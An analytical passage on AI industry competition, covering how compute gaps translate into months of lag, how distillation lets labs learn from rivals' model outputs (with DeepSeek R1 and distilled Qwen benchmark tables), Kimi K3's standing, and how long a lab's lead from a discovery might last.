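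A steady lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. Mozilla calculates that its 4.4-month lag lets closed models complete tasks 1.74 times as long, given that their task length doubles every 5.5 months:

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

### Learning from a rival's answers

The o1 case shows how far a rival can get by knowing that a method works and rebuilding it from hints. Distillation doesn't require even that, because a lab only needs access to the other model's answers. DeepSeek demonstrated it by fine-tuning several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results on the AIME mathematics contest, on MATH, a set of mostly easier problems, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test:

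| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The MATH score alone makes the smallest model look closer to R1 than it is. With a 25th of R1's active parameters, it nearly matches R1 on MATH, but its AIME score is almost two thirds lower than R1's. On GPQA, where guessing among four answers gives 25%, it does only slightly better than chance.

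Copying can also happen on a much larger scale. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Ho estimates that if MiniMax had 10 million exchanges with Claude, as alleged, and each contained 10,000 tokens, it could have collected around 100 billion tokens. That is 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used for the Qwen models.

Distillation works between different architectures. R1 is a mixture of experts, while the Qwen models in the table use all their parameters for every token. If a lab found a successor to the transformer and sold access to it, rivals could train transformers on its answers and pick up some of its abilities without learning the design. Those transformers would not gain the successor's efficiency, and they might be unable to learn abilities that depend on the new design.

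Distillation copies even ordinary abilities imperfectly. Small student models often lose factual knowledge, and they may do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse elsewhere. A lab probably still needs to do its own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of task. The leading lab can also keep its best model private or restrict it to chosen customers, which would leave rivals with only older models to copy.

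### Can a lab make up for a tenth of the compute?

Ho argues that a lab with ten times less compute than the leaders probably can't compete fully at the frontier. To close the gap, the lab needs something that helps it more than it helps the leaders. New inventions and copying don't do this reliably, because the leaders invent and copy too. Distillation favours the follower, but Ho guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold rather than tenfold.

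We can check this roughly against the measured lags. On the newer estimates given earlier, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. A lab with equally good methods and a tenth of the leader's compute should then be about a year behind. A lag of four months corresponds to a gap of

10^(4/12) ≈ 2.2

and a lag of eight months to a gap of 4.6. Followers would then have made up a factor of roughly two to five, which fits Ho's guess well.

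But this check depends on an uncertain growth rate. If effective compute grew thirtyfold a year, a tenfold gap would equal a lag of only eight months. A shortage of compute could then roughly account for the lag on private benchmarks, without distillation or any other factor.

Kimi K3 is the strongest case against Ho's argument, which predates it by three months. It came second on one independent general index and third on another. Interconnects judges that it cut the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5, with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic or OpenAI. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, Kimi K3's 95-day lag at release corresponds to a 1.8-fold gap in effective compute. If Moonshot AI really had a tenth of the leaders' compute, it made up most of the difference.

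Nobody outside the company knows whether it did. The tenfold figure compares Anthropic's spending with that of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, not Moonshot AI. Chinese labs have also had fewer users to serve, so they could devote a larger share of their chips to training, and they reportedly get meaningful amounts of compute by skirting export controls, according to Interconnects. The gap in training compute may therefore be smaller than the gap in spending.

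Interconnects argues that distillation contributed at most a little to K3, and that following is cheaper than inventing because American labs spend a lot to find the next big step. The second point is convincing, since a follower can skip many failed experiments. It explains how a lab gets close to the frontier but not how it would take the lead.

K3's strength was also uneven. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government evaluators tested its hacking ability, including whether it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their selected benchmarks,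 but their firm still preferred Fable for daily work. K3 shows that a lab with fewer resources can come within a few months of the leaders on many tests, but it does not show that compute has stopped mattering.

### How long would a lead last?

A discovery gives its owner a lead of roughly

lead = time to learn the idea + time to make it work + time to train a model with it

Suppose a rival needs one month to learn the idea, two to make it work and three to train the new model. The discoverer's lead is then six months, and even a complete leak on the first day would shorten it by only one month. Three months is realistic for a large training run. *A.X K2 Technical Report* describes plans to train a 688-billion-parameter model for about 70 days on 512 chips.

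The lead depends on the kind of discovery. The figures here, in months, are invented but show where the time might go:

| Discovery | Learn | Make it work | Train | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An architecture published in a paper | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| A training method known from hints | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| A secret design that pays off only at large scale | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 |

A published architecture can take longer to spread than a partly secret training method, because labs usually have to test it at large scale and train a new base model. Gated DeltaNet, for example, took about a year and a half to reach frontier models. Labs also had little reason to hurry, because it offered at most about a twofold saving. An architecture that offered a tenfold saving would probably spread much faster.

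A design that helps only at large scale gives a rich lab two advantages. Poorer rivals may not be able to confirm that the design works, and they benefit less from it once they have it. If its efficiency gain grows in proportion to C^0.4, where C is training compute, a lab with ten times the compute gets 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times the gain. The tenfold gap then becomes 25-fold when measured by the compute the old architecture would need to match each lab's results, even though both labs use the new one.

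Rivals take even longer to match a new chip, because they have to design one and build up production. Ho doubts that the compute gap between American and Chinese labs will narrow much in two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. He is much less sure about the longer run.

AI researchers could speed up the work of getting an idea to function much more easily than they could speed up a training run, so training would make up a larger share of the remaining lead. They would also help the leading lab make its next discovery. If rivals take six months to copy each major discovery, a lab that makes one a year is ahead for half the year. If it makes two a year, its rivals never fully catch up, even though they copy everything.
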